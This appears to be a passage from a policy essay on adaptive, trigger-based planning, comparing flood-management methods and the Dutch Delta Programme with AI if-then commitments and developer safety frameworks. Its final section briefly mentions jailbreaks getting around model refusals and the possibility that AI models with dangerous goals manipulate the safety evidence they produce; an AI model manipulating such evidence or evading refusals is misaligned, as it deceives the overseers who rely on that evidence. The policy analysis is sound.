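The conditions for preferring the adaptive plan are slightly looser if the legislature compares largest regrets. The best possible scores are 10 under slow progress and 0 under fast progress, so the middle rules have regrets of 6 and 5, respectively. The adaptive plan's regrets are 1 + 17f under slow progress and 41 − 37d under fast progress. Its largest regret is no higher than the middle rules' 6 only if f is at most about 0.29 and d is at least about 0.946.

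Adaptation does better when plans are judged by expected value. Suppose d is 0.8 and f is 0.1, so the adaptive plan averages 7.3 under slow progress and −11.4 under fast progress. If p is the chance of fast progress, the plan's expected value is 7.3 − 18.7p, compared with 4 − 9p for the middle rules. The adaptive plan beats the middle rules if p is below about 34%, but light rules with no monitoring beat both if p is below about 9%.

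People can use the 34% threshold without agreeing on an exact probability of fast progress, because they only need to decide whether that probability is above or below 34%. Even that may be hard, because the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the AI Futures forecasters would probably disagree about which it is.

All these comparisons average over successes and failures of the switch, although a country goes through fast AI progress only once. If the legislature treats a missed signal as a separate worst case, it compares the adaptive plan's −41 with the middle rules' −5. The middle rules are then more robust unless detection is certain and false alarms are impossible, because a false alarm scores −8.

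The adaptive plan would do better with a safer starting point. Suppose it starts with the middle rules, as in the licensing bill with a trigger clause. Under slow progress, it might then score 3, or −9 after a false alarm. Under fast progress, it might score −2, or −6 after a missed signal. Its average under fast progress is −6 + 4d, which beats −5 if the detection rate d is above 0.25. The required detection rate falls from 97% to 25% because the country has a tolerable law even if nobody notices the danger. This gives planners a strong reason to strengthen the basic plan before they set triggers, as Walker recommends.

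A safer start has its own cost. The plan's average regret under slow progress is at least 7, so by largest regret it never beats the plain middle rules, whose largest regret is 6. On expected value, with d at 0.8 and f at 0.1, the best choice changes as fast progress becomes more likely:

| Chance of fast progress | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Light rules |
| About 9–34% | Start light, turn strict on a signal |
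| About 34–50% | Middle rules |
| About 50–81% | Start with the middle rules, turn strict on a signal |
| Above about 81% | Strict rules |

The exact boundaries depend on invented scores. But the example shows that a planner choosing between fixed and adaptive rules has to consider the starting rules, the reliability of the switch, the chance of fast progress, and how to compare outcomes.

### Robust Decision Making

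Planners usually have to consider many futures and options. Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method from RAND, tests plans against thousands of simulated futures. Analysts first agree with the people involved on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties. They then simulate each plan in the different futures. In a step called scenario discovery, they use a statistical algorithm to find the combinations of conditions in which each plan fails. Finally, they compare the trade-offs between plans, improve the most promising ones, and repeat the tests.

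*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2020) describes a climate study in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert (2000) compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They used a search algorithm to select 1,611 plausible futures and calculated each policy's regret in each one. The combination was the best choice if climate damage was at least moderately likely and the economy departed from the textbook model, for example because people learn about a new technology by adopting it.

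The combined policy was adaptive. The government would return the tax to its starting level in a recession and end a subsidy once the technology had clearly succeeded or failed in the market. Robalino and Lempert did not examine whether later legislatures would follow these rules.

RDM has a reputation for producing static plans because it includes no instructions for making a plan robust, but in practice analysts often add signposts and triggers. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, adopt a rule from earlier work by Hamarat and co-authors for choosing between fixed actions and monitoring. If an uncertain factor contributes to every way the plan can fail, planners should take a fixed action against it now. If it contributes to only one kind of failure, they should monitor it and prepare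 a response.

The rule gives planners a starting point for choosing between hedging and monitoring, which Adaptive Policymaking lacked, but it ignores how likely the response is to work. For example, light licensing might fail in one way if progress is fast and in another if danger spreads to small models. The rule would recommend monitoring for both failures, even if the switch to strict rules succeeded only 80% of the time.

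### RDM and DAPP on the same river

Kwakkel and colleagues compared RDM with DAPP on the Waas, the imaginary river that Haasnoot and colleagues had used to test Adaptation Pathways. Both methods used the same model and uncertainties, and both covered 100 years. The uncertainties included 30 versions of the climate, seven patterns of land use, and how easily dikes break. The planners could choose from 20 measures, such as higher dikes, side channels, floating houses and earlier evacuation, and wanted to limit deaths, flood damage and costs.

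The RDM analysis began with 5,000 simulated futures without any new policy. Flood damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them. Severe climate change and urban growth occurred together in 91% of those 972 futures, and damage exceeded €50 billion in 90% of all futures with that combination.

Kwakkel and colleagues then tested five policies. The two most promising were building dikes half a metre higher than needed for a flood expected once in 500 years, and giving the river more room. When they tightened the limit on damage to €10 billion, they found that neither policy was enough if cities grew and the climate changed moderately or severely. Combining the higher dikes with other measures helped, but severe climate change still caused many of the remaining failures.

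They therefore added a trigger. Their signpost was the number of days on which the river's flow fell below 1,200 cubic metres a second, averaged over 30 years. They used low flow to plan for floods because earlier work on the Rhine had found it to be one of the best indicators of climate change. If the readings strongly suggested severe change, planners would raise the dikes to withstand a flood expected once in 1,000 years. This reduced deaths, damage and costs further.

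The improvement is some evidence for adaptive plans over fixed ones. But the simulated planners always raise the dikes when the trigger fires, so the test doesn't show whether real planners would. The simpler dike policy also wasn't entirely fixed, since planners kept updating the dike height as new river measurements came in, which is normal practice in the Netherlands.

For DAPP, Kwakkel and colleagues used an algorithm to search for good pathways, each with up to three actions and rules for moving from one to the next. The algorithm scored pathways on the average and spread of deaths, damage and costs, and ended with a set of 11. Cheaper pathways generally protected people less well. Some cost much less on average than the most expensive ones and protected people almost as well, but their costs were harder to predict.

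| | RDM | DAPP |
|---|---|---|
| Options tested | 14 policies | 1,000 pathways |
| Futures per option | 5,000 | 200 |
| Simulation runs | 70,000 | 200,000 |
| Result | One adaptive plan | 11 pathways |
| When planners switch | When low flows suggest severe climate change | When floods of a set severity have occurred in the past five years |

The pathways switched only after a flood had done damage, while the RDM plan could switch beforehand. An AI law modeled on the pathways would tighten after a serious incident, and one modeled on the RDM plan would tighten when evaluators measured faster progress. Kwakkel and colleagues attribute the difference to how they set up the search, and suggest adding the low-flow signpost to the search.

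Neither method produced a clearly better plan. When Kwakkel and colleagues scored the RDM plan on the same measures as the 11 pathways, no pathway was better or worse than it on every measure. The only solution that appeared in both analyses was raising the dikes to the 1-in-1,000 standard.

The methods differed more in what planners could learn from them. Scenario discovery identified which combinations of conditions made a policy fail, and therefore which signposts to watch. The pathway search covered far more options and showed which later actions each first step left open. The RDM result also depended on the analysts, who had to choose which policy to improve after each round.

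Kwakkel and colleagues conclude that RDM and DAPP complement each other. Planners can use RDM to find signposts and then design pathways based on them, or design the pathways first and use RDM to look for conditions in which they fail. All three researchers helped to create DAPP, and they tested both methods on a single imaginary river, so the study is better evidence of how the methods work than of which one a government should use.

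### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

Both methods need a definition of robustness. According to Kwakkel and Haasnoot, RDM analysts usually first count the futures in which a plan is good enough, then compare the leading plans by regret. DAPP planners typically ask only whether a plan meets its targets. Choosing the plan that is good enough in the widest range of futures is called robust satisficing.

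The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether this is a rational way to decide. They don't think the methods' track record can settle the question, because the methods are new and the decisions take decades to play out, so they look at the reasons for the rule itself.

Robust satisficing is attractive mainly because it keeps people from relying on a best guess. A policy that is ideal under one set of probabilities may be disastrous under another that fits the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad compare these sets of probabilities to the members of a committee. Someone who maximises expected value using a best guess follows one member, and someone who looks only at the worst case follows the most pessimistic one. Robust satisficing counts how many members find each option acceptable. This is also a reason not to treat the 97% figure from the licensing example as decisive,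 since it comes from a worst-case test that ignores how well the light rules do if progress is slow.

Counting futures is also a problem because the result depends on how analysts divide them. Suppose the light rules are acceptable if progress is slow and unacceptable if it is fast, so they pass in one future out of two. If analysts split slow progress into three versions, the light rules pass in three futures out of four, although nothing about AI has changed. To say that a plan works in "most" futures, analysts need to give each future a weight. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that these weights are really probabilities, which nobody is supposed to be able to supply under deep uncertainty.

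Analysts who count sets of probabilities instead of futures could argue that their weights need not be probabilities, because none of the sets is the true one. But researchers in this field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that true ones exist. Analysts who count futures can't make this argument, since exactly one future will occur.

Another objection is that robust satisficing seems to permit wasteful choices. A climate policy might keep emissions and costs acceptable in enough futures even though another policy would do better in every one of them. Mogensen and Thorstad think planners can easily fix this by requiring a plan to be robustly good enough and then using other tests to reject any plan that is worse than an alternative in every future.

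They also argue for the rule by analogy with elections. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. If two versions of the mix are on the ballot and each gets 30%, taxes alone win with 40%. Under approval voting, where people can vote for every option they find acceptable, supporters of the mix can back both versions. Planners face the same problem when they count how often each option comes out best, because they can divide almost any policy into several versions. An adaptive plan with ten possible trigger levels could lose just because its versions compete with one another. Robust satisficing avoids this because it works like approval voting.

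The argument works only if "acceptable" means meeting a fixed standard. If planners define it by regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which plan wins. In the licensing example, with a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the adaptive plan that starts light has a largest regret of 11.4, and the middle rules win with 6. Suppose the options also include a reckless bill that scores 20 under slow progress and −100 under fast progress. The bill raises the best score under slow progress from 10 to 20, so the middle rules' largest regret rises to 16 and the adaptive plan's rises only to 12.7, which makes the adaptive plan the winner.

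Lempert and his co-authors prefer to use regret because decision makers want choices that won't look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding these reversals. They also think a fixed standard suits catastrophes better, since an outcome can be disastrous even if no available policy could have prevented it. If the legislature rejects any policy that averages below −10 in either scenario, the middle rules meet the standard, and the adaptive plan that starts light meets it only with a detection rate of at least 84%.

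Mogensen and Thorstad stop short of endorsing robust satisficing. Approval voting may be better than counting first choices, but other voting methods don't need a standard of "good enough", and planners might do better with a rule based on one of those.

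## What does the record in water management show?

Planners have written many adaptive plans since 2013, but there is much less evidence that governments have changed course because a signpost reached its trigger. The Dutch Delta Programme, which covers flood safety, fresh water and climate-proof land use, has gone further than most. When signs of faster sea-level rise appeared, the programme commissioned more research and left the schedule for its works unchanged. It called for a change of course in 2026, at a review already scheduled for that year.

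A published plan shows only that somebody completed the first eight of the ten DAPP steps. Evidence that the plan worked would need to show that a signpost reached its trigger, officials decided in time, and the next measure took effect before the old one failed.

### Many studies, few completed plans

For their 2024 review, Haasnoot and colleagues collected every paper that cited at least one of three influential works on adaptive pathways. They filtered the papers by keyword, then by reading them, and added a few others they came across.

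| Papers | Number |
|---|---|
| Citing one of the three works | 1,442 |
| Using the words "pathway" and "adapt" in the title, abstract or keywords | 355 |
| Analysed in depth | 238 |
| With a case study | 167 |
| With a case study that involved stakeholders | 68 |
| Naming indicators to monitor | 18 |
| Setting values that trigger an action | 13 |

Haasnoot and colleagues say that involving stakeholders, such as residents, farmers and water managers, may inform real decisions but does not mean that the study led to an adaptive plan. The 13 papers with trigger values are also weak evidence, because researchers typically set those values so that a computer model could generate pathways.

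The count leaves out plans that were not written up in a journal. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore also used guidance documents, workshops and their own experience, and found that planners in the Netherlands, New Zealand, Australia, Britain, the United States and Bangladesh had adopted the approach. Applications in poorer countries remain rare, especially in Africa and South America. Haasnoot and colleagues also cite a study of 61 coastal regions that found some evidence of pathways-like planning in only eight, most of them rich.

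Four researchers who have all worked on the method conclude that pathways planning has moved from theory into practice, but they found "limited evidence of plan implementation". They relied mostly on planning documents and their own experience to judge how the method had helped decision makers. Their unfavourable finding is therefore easier to trust than their favourable ones, such as their conclusion that the approach has given decision makers more confidence.

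Haasnoot and colleagues give three reasons why governments have fully carried out so few pathways. First, most planning law and zoning is static, so a plan with several possible futures does not fit into it easily. Second, decision makers are reluctant to leave developers uncertain about future rules. A company that wants to build on a low coast needs to know whether the dike will still be there in 30 years, and under an adaptive plan that may depend on how much the sea rises. Third, developers want to make money from the land soon, and the politicians who grant permission face elections every few years.

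American law allows agencies to write adaptive plans for water management, but judges have rejected some because the agencies did not specify how they would meet their legal duties. A survey of 13 Australian projects found that many councils had used pathways in their decisions, but nobody was sure who was responsible for the next steps or who would pay for them.

Haasnoot and colleagues consider long-term funding critical, and a case from New Zealand's Hutt River shows why. Planners had shown that flood measures could be introduced in stages, but residents asked for the most drastic one immediately, which meant moving people out to make room for the river. Money was available then and might not have been later, and the residents thought it unfair to leave the affected households in doubt. They were judging whether a later government would keep its promise, which a pathways map does not show.

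New Zealand has put DAPP at the centre of its national guidance on coastal planning. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (Lawrence, Gallop and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten years of practice there. It reports progress in designing monitoring systems, signals and triggers, in planning how to move communities away from the coast in stages, and in using games to prepare decision makers for uncertainty. It also identifies large untapped opportunities to draw on Māori knowledge and values.

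Yet they begin from what they call an implementation gap. People know a good deal about the likely effects of climate change, but "concrete pre-emptive action is elusive". They see DAPP as part of the remedy, so they don't treat the gap as evidence against it. However, most of the progress they list is in planning, which a country could do without ever acting on a trigger. Judy Lawrence also co-wrote the 2024 review, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

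### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Delta Programme has a legal basis and long-term funding. Its partners include the national government and the regional water boards. A delta commissioner, currently Co Verdaas, presents its proposals to the cabinet. The draft national climate adaptation strategy also follows the logic of pathways. According to Rijksoverheid's *Volgende stap om Nederland weerbaar te houden bij klimaatverandering* (2026), the speed of climate change determines which choices come up when.

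Several bodies do the monitoring. The programme has a Signal Group (Deltaprogramma, 2023). The annual report for 2025 discusses the group alongside new climate scenarios from KNMI, the national weather institute, as part of the programme's second six-year review. KNMI also studies the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet and possible changes in ocean currents. Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the main waterways, checks whether the storm surge barriers close when they should.

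*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes what planners can monitor. Van Alphen worked on the delta commissioner's staff, so the paper is partly an insider's account. Sea level and river flow usually give earlier signals than flood damage, because they are closer to the cause of the problem. Flood damage has many causes, but officials may find it more convincing because it bears directly on their objectives. Planners can also watch for convenient moments to act, such as when an old structure needs major maintenance.

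By 2018, there were signs that the sea might rise faster and further than the programme's scenarios assumed. Haasnoot and colleagues report that these signals had led to more research but had not yet hastened or changed any part of the plan. They consider this a proper use of signals whose consequences are still unclear.

The infrastructure minister and the delta commissioner later commissioned a larger research programme, which ran for six years and ended in 2026. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), a letter from the minister to parliament, summarises the results. The researchers tested the country's water system against fixed amounts of sea-level rise, from half a metre to five metres, regardless of when these might occur. They chose this approach in 2019 because climate scenarios change so often.

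| Sea-level rise | Expected consequence |
|---|---|
| From 0.4 m | IJmuiden, on the North Sea coast, depends on pumps to get river water out to sea |
| From 0.6 m | The present storm surge barriers close more often, which hinders shipping and harms tidal nature |
| From 0.8–1.0 m | The Afsluitdijk, the dam between the IJsselmeer and the sea, depends on pumps |
| 1 m | 60% of the main flood defences, over 2,100 km, need to be higher and wider than in 2050 |
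| At least 3 m | The present approach to flood safety is still technically feasible |
| 5 m | Adding sand to the coast still works, but takes far more sand |

Most of these are adaptation tipping points or close to them. The minister concludes that sea-level rise does not require a decision this century to change the main flood strategy, which relies on dikes and on barriers that close only in storms. Two of the largest barriers, the Maeslantkering near Rotterdam and the Oosterscheldekering further south, will need replacing between 2070 and 2100 because of their age rather than sea-level rise. The sea will probably have risen by about 70 centimetres by then.

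So for flood safety, the Dutch seem to have lost little by doing research first. If the government had ordered new barriers in 2018, it would probably have replaced the old ones decades early. But the minister's conclusion holds only if there is enough space, sand, clay, money and capacity to do the work. It also has little bearing on fresh water. Until the sea has risen by half a metre, water shortages will come mainly from drought and low river flow, so a government that monitored only sea level would miss them.

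The programme reviews its course every six years (Deltaprogramma, 2026). The second review started in mid-2023, and Verdaas presented the results on 7 September 2026. According to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from the water board HHNK, the partners examined which choices still hold, which to improve or adjust, and where the country needs to prepare an alternative.

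Verdaas's main conclusion was that continuing on the current course is not an option. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) lists what he asked for:

- Spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing should rise from about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2%.
- IJmuiden needs new pumps, at a cost of around €2 billion, and the Afsluitdijk will need them later.
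- Preparations to replace the Maeslantkering should start now.
- The IJsselmeer should hold more water for dry summers, an option that Haasnoot and colleagues had included in their worked example in 2013.
- Land use will have to change in the most vulnerable areas, and some farmers may have to grow different crops as the water becomes saltier.

This fits the minister's letter better than it first appears, because the dikes and barriers stay and most of the new demands concern fresh water, drainage, land use and money. Two of the demands illustrate pathways reasoning. The pumps at IJmuiden have a known tipping point, and the programme aims to start work on them before the sea level reaches that point. The Maeslantkering may last until 2070 or later, but a replacement has a long lead time.

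A trigger would have committed the government to a response in advance. The 2026 review was scheduled by date, and it could have recommended almost anything, as in the reassessments of Adaptive Policymaking. The weather may also have affected how the programme presented it. The Rhine had just fallen to its lowest level in 80 years, and Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) cited that summer's drought as new evidence of the country's vulnerability.

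The latest annual report, Deltaprogramma (2026), came out on 15 September. It calls for more intensive work on flood safety, fresh water and land use. It also calls for the country to reserve space for stronger dikes along all large waters, which keeps open the option of building them later at little immediate cost.

The government has not yet found all the money. The infrastructure minister has postponed a number of projects and cut funding for water quality and drought measures, according to ANP's *Karremans bezweert gepauzeerde projecten later weer te hervatten*. He said the postponed projects would eventually resume and the cuts mostly affected regional work that the water boards would now have to handle themselves. Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro* reports that the Delta Fund, which pays for large water projects, needs about €40 billion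 until 2050 and has €28 billion. The province of Zuid-Holland has asked the government to close the gap and warns that dike works could fall behind.

A storm surge barrier that does not close reliably can reach its tipping point long before sea level rise would bring it there, so planners who monitor only the climate can set its sell-by date too late. In 2025, two of the six Dutch storm surge barriers did not meet the legal requirements, according to EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*. The Maeslantkering is allowed to fail at most once in a hundred closures, and its control software needs replacing. Rijkswaterstaat's water safety adviser says that there have been many technical improvements since, and that the government has dropped some new construction projects to pay for maintenance.

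The Dutch record is therefore good on monitoring and analysis. It is too early to say whether the government will pay for the response.

### London and New York

British planners came to similar ideas at about the same time. They started from the weaknesses of their flood defences because they could not tell how fast the sea would rise. In 2012, the Environment Agency published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the tidal Thames. Haasnoot and colleagues name it, along with the Delta Programme and New York's climate planning, as a case where officials monitor for signals in practice. The indicators in these plans cover climate change, population and land use, the effects of floods, vulnerability, and changes in what people value. British and Australian guides to adaptation use the Thames as an example, which shows that the plan influenced other planners but not whether its indicators led to timely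 decisions.

New York's officials, like the Dutch, planned to review their work every six years, but Hurricane Sandy did more than the review schedule to speed up their decisions. After the storm, residents were less willing to accept risk, and the city was able to take near-term measures as part of its adaptation pathways. But disasters are an unreliable way to prompt action. The damage has already happened by the time officials respond, and Haasnoot and colleagues warn that emergency responses can crowd out preparation for future risks.

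### Do adaptive plans encourage delay?

One criticism of adaptive planning is that it gives politicians a respectable reason to put off expensive work. They can say that the trigger hasn't fired yet, or that they need more research before setting one.

Supporters can reply that a proper plan, unlike a politician's promise to "keep the matter under review", includes a decision node, a date after which further waiting means missing the target. This is a good reply when planners have calculated the thresholds, but many have not. Haasnoot and colleagues note that people often disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and suggest that planners can start by ordering the measures and leaving the thresholds vague. That may help people agree on a plan, but it also removes the date that was supposed to prevent delay.

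On the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, communities learned from a pathways study that they could spread out their investments instead of taking every action soon. Both residents and decision makers were relieved. Whether the delay was sensible scheduling or procrastination depends on whether the communities make the later investments on time.

In a contrasting case studied by Carstens and co-authors, people who took part in pathways workshops came to understand the uncertainty about sea-level rise better, then used what they had learned to argue for static solutions. They thought the law limited what they could do, had no experience with adaptive plans, and did not want to prescribe future actions that might be hard to enforce. This is some evidence against the idea that pathways planning always leads to delay, but it also shows that officials may reject triggers because they doubt anyone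 will honour them.

Haasnoot makes a much stronger claim in *10 years of adaptive pathways planning*, a summary of the 2024 review written for a wider audience, that pathways planning "helps to accelerate adaptation". The review offers little support for this. It includes examples of planners who thought further ahead or found new options, but no measurement of whether places with pathways built anything sooner than places without them.

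A related criticism is that pathways favour small steps. Planners who work from one threshold to the next look for the next measure that will keep the present system going, and they may never ask whether people should live or farm somewhere else. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that most pathways so far have been incremental. They have three replies:

- Planners can test their measures against extreme conditions, beyond 2100 if necessary, to find where the small steps run out. A study of part of Miami found that flood structures could buy time, but that land use would have to change in the end.
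- Planners can start from a future they want and work backwards to the decisions that lead there.
- A series of small successes can add up to a large change.

The Dutch government has done the first of these. The research programme tested the coast against a five-metre rise and examined alternatives such as building out into the sea or adapting to higher water. Verdaas now says that technology alone won't be enough. The third reply is weaker, because small steps can make large ones harder. If a slightly higher dike encourages people to build more houses behind it, moving the community later becomes more difficult. Small steps are safe only if planners also protect the larger options, for example by reserving land.

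### What the record can't settle

The plans are young compared with the changes they are meant to handle. The main papers on the method date from 2012 and 2013, and the Dutch don't expect to replace their largest barriers until at least 2070. If few planners have switched pathways, one reason may be that few switches were due. The lack of switches is therefore poor evidence that triggers fail, and no evidence that they work.

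No country has run a fixed plan alongside its adaptive one, the comparison Dewar and colleagues said would be needed. Comparing places that use pathways with places that don't would not solve the problem, because the places that use them most thoroughly might have coped well with any method. Haasnoot and colleagues found the most thorough applications in places with money and programmes lasting many years, and western Europe already had a tradition of building water defences to last a century.

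Sea level also changes slowly enough that a government can take years to respond without much harm. The Dutch had their warning signals by 2018, finished the research in June 2026 and revised the strategy that September, and their flood strategy still appears to be sound. Eight years would be far too long for the legislature in the licensing example if dangerous AI abilities appeared within months. But that legislature would find out much sooner whether its trigger worked, while the Dutch may not know until the second half of the century whether they replaced the Maeslantkering in time.

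## Which trigger-based policies exist for AI?

Several AI developers have promised to add safeguards when their models gain certain dangerous abilities, and some laws place extra duties on developers whose models or revenues exceed a certain size. Proposed triggers for governments include a treaty under which the United States and China would halt risky training. Most of these policies pair a threshold with a single response. They rarely state how long the response takes to prepare, or what finding would justify relaxing a rule.

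### The parts of a trigger-based policy

Anyone writing a policy of this kind has to settle six things:

- what to measure
- the threshold
- the required response
- the deadline for the response
- who decides that the threshold has been reached
- what happens if the response isn't ready in time

The trigger clause in the licensing example covers the first three and specifies who decides, but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify what developers may do while the regulator is still hiring staff. If they may keep training, a slow regulator prolongs the period under the middle bill. If they must stop, they have a strong reason to help the regulator get ready.

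### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have particular safeguards ready by the time a model has a particular dangerous ability, and to postpone developing or releasing the model if they aren't. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the early versions of this idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He calls the dangerous ability a tripwire capability, while companies use other names, such as capability threshold.

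His main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one, and very few of them would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone with access to it.

Karnofsky describes the novice fairly precisely, as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant experience. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. The developer then has to meet two conditions:

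- It may deploy the model only in ways that make even a determined user reliably fail to get such advice.
- It may store the model only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The second condition matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Developers could not yet meet the first when Karnofsky wrote, since users could still "jailbreak" models, or get around the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even store it. It would probably have to pause development once tests showed that the model was close to the tripwire.

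Ideally, researchers would give the model to one group of novices and only search engines and textbooks to another, then see which group managed to make a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute. They could also have a human expert stand in for a future model and advise novices by chat, to learn which steps advice helps with most.

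Most tests in 2024, such as questions about biology, were far easier than advising someone on weapons. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it is one. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice. A model that passes one might still be harmless, but no better test would remain to check this, so the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

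The same paper lists six candidate tripwires:

- advising a non-expert on making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging weapons of this kind
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- making professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, much more cost-effective
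- automating or greatly accelerating research and development (R&D) on AI itself

Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He left out risks that developers can remove quickly and cheaply, because they can do so as soon as the risk seems plausible, without waiting for a trigger. In adaptive planning, such measures are called low-regret actions. He also left out threats such as large-scale fraud, where banks might prevent most of the damage by improving their defences after the first incidents.

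He acknowledges that the list is rough and based on conversations with experts and informal estimates of damage. He considers the case for the two cyber tripwires weaker than the case for some of the others. A developer that waited for thorough research might not have it before a dangerous model arrived.

Karnofsky's main argument for if-then commitments is that they prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing AI development unnecessarily. People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability soon can expect the commitment to require safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than the tests.

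The second half of that bargain is too optimistic, because the sceptics would have to pay for more than tests. Karnofsky himself thinks that preventing jailbreaks and securing weights could take years of preparation, or even scientific breakthroughs, so a developer that wants both in place on time has to start paying for them well before any test is positive. The sceptics do still avoid the largest burden, holding back useful models that turn out to be safe.

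In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky concedes that tests will probably never completely rule out a tripwire capability, and that some of the people most worried about near-term danger are unlikely to find any framework of if-then commitments cautious enough. He also considers such commitments a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. He does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, so he wants regulation in the end.

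A company that takes precautions risks falling behind competitors that don't. Karnofsky suggests that early commitments include an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a competitor that isn't complying is close to building more capable models. Companies would find such a commitment easier to make, but it could lapse in the kind of race that makes accidents more likely.

### The Seoul commitments

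If-then commitments already had some official support when Karnofsky published his primer. In a 2024 policy paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many co-authors had called for commitments that take effect when AI systems show red-line capabilities. That May, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

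Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless the company reduces them. It would also explain how the company would stay below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

The signatories therefore promised to write if-then commitments but did not agree on any particular trigger. A company could keep this promise and still set its thresholds so high that they made little difference. Governments could have addressed this by setting common thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop some, but the agreement contained no numbers.

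### What the company frameworks require

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had frameworks by 2024, but they differed in how they responded when a model reached a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. In the category that included biological weapons, a model reached one threshold if it gave meaningfully better help that would enable people with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a threat. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. It also had to protect the weights of models that reached the high level.

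Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar threshold, for models that significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. But the company would choose safeguards case by case instead of assigning them to thresholds in advance. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause or add other protections, such as more precise early-warning tests. The framework was harder for outsiders to check than OpenAI's and closer to a reassessment in Adaptive Policymaking, in which a trigger mainly commits planners to further analysis. Both companies have revised their frameworks since then.

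Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has a table that lists the company's plan and its recommendations for the industry separately for each threshold.

One of its thresholds closely resembles the trigger in the licensing example. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold reached if AI progress doubled in speed, research automation was a plausible cause, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

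"Double" here refers to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, so doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough. In Anthropic's example, companies normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together make training nine times as effective. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it by as much, the threshold isn't reached, because Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway improvement.

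The company's plan for this threshold includes:

- ambitious research into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- central logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic checks of how its models behave and what they are inclined to do
- in-house testers who are better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programme together
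- public risk reports, with at least one outside reviewer

The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make anyone, including users backed by leading states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals. Since AI systems may by then be producing much of the safety evidence, the developer should consider whether they have manipulated it.

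Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these standards alone. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that have reached the AI research threshold or soon will. The first is when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, in which case Anthropic has to match them.

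Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation and quite a likely one. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it isn't obliged to. The policy also adds a second signpost, the state of the competition, which may be harder to assess than the first. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

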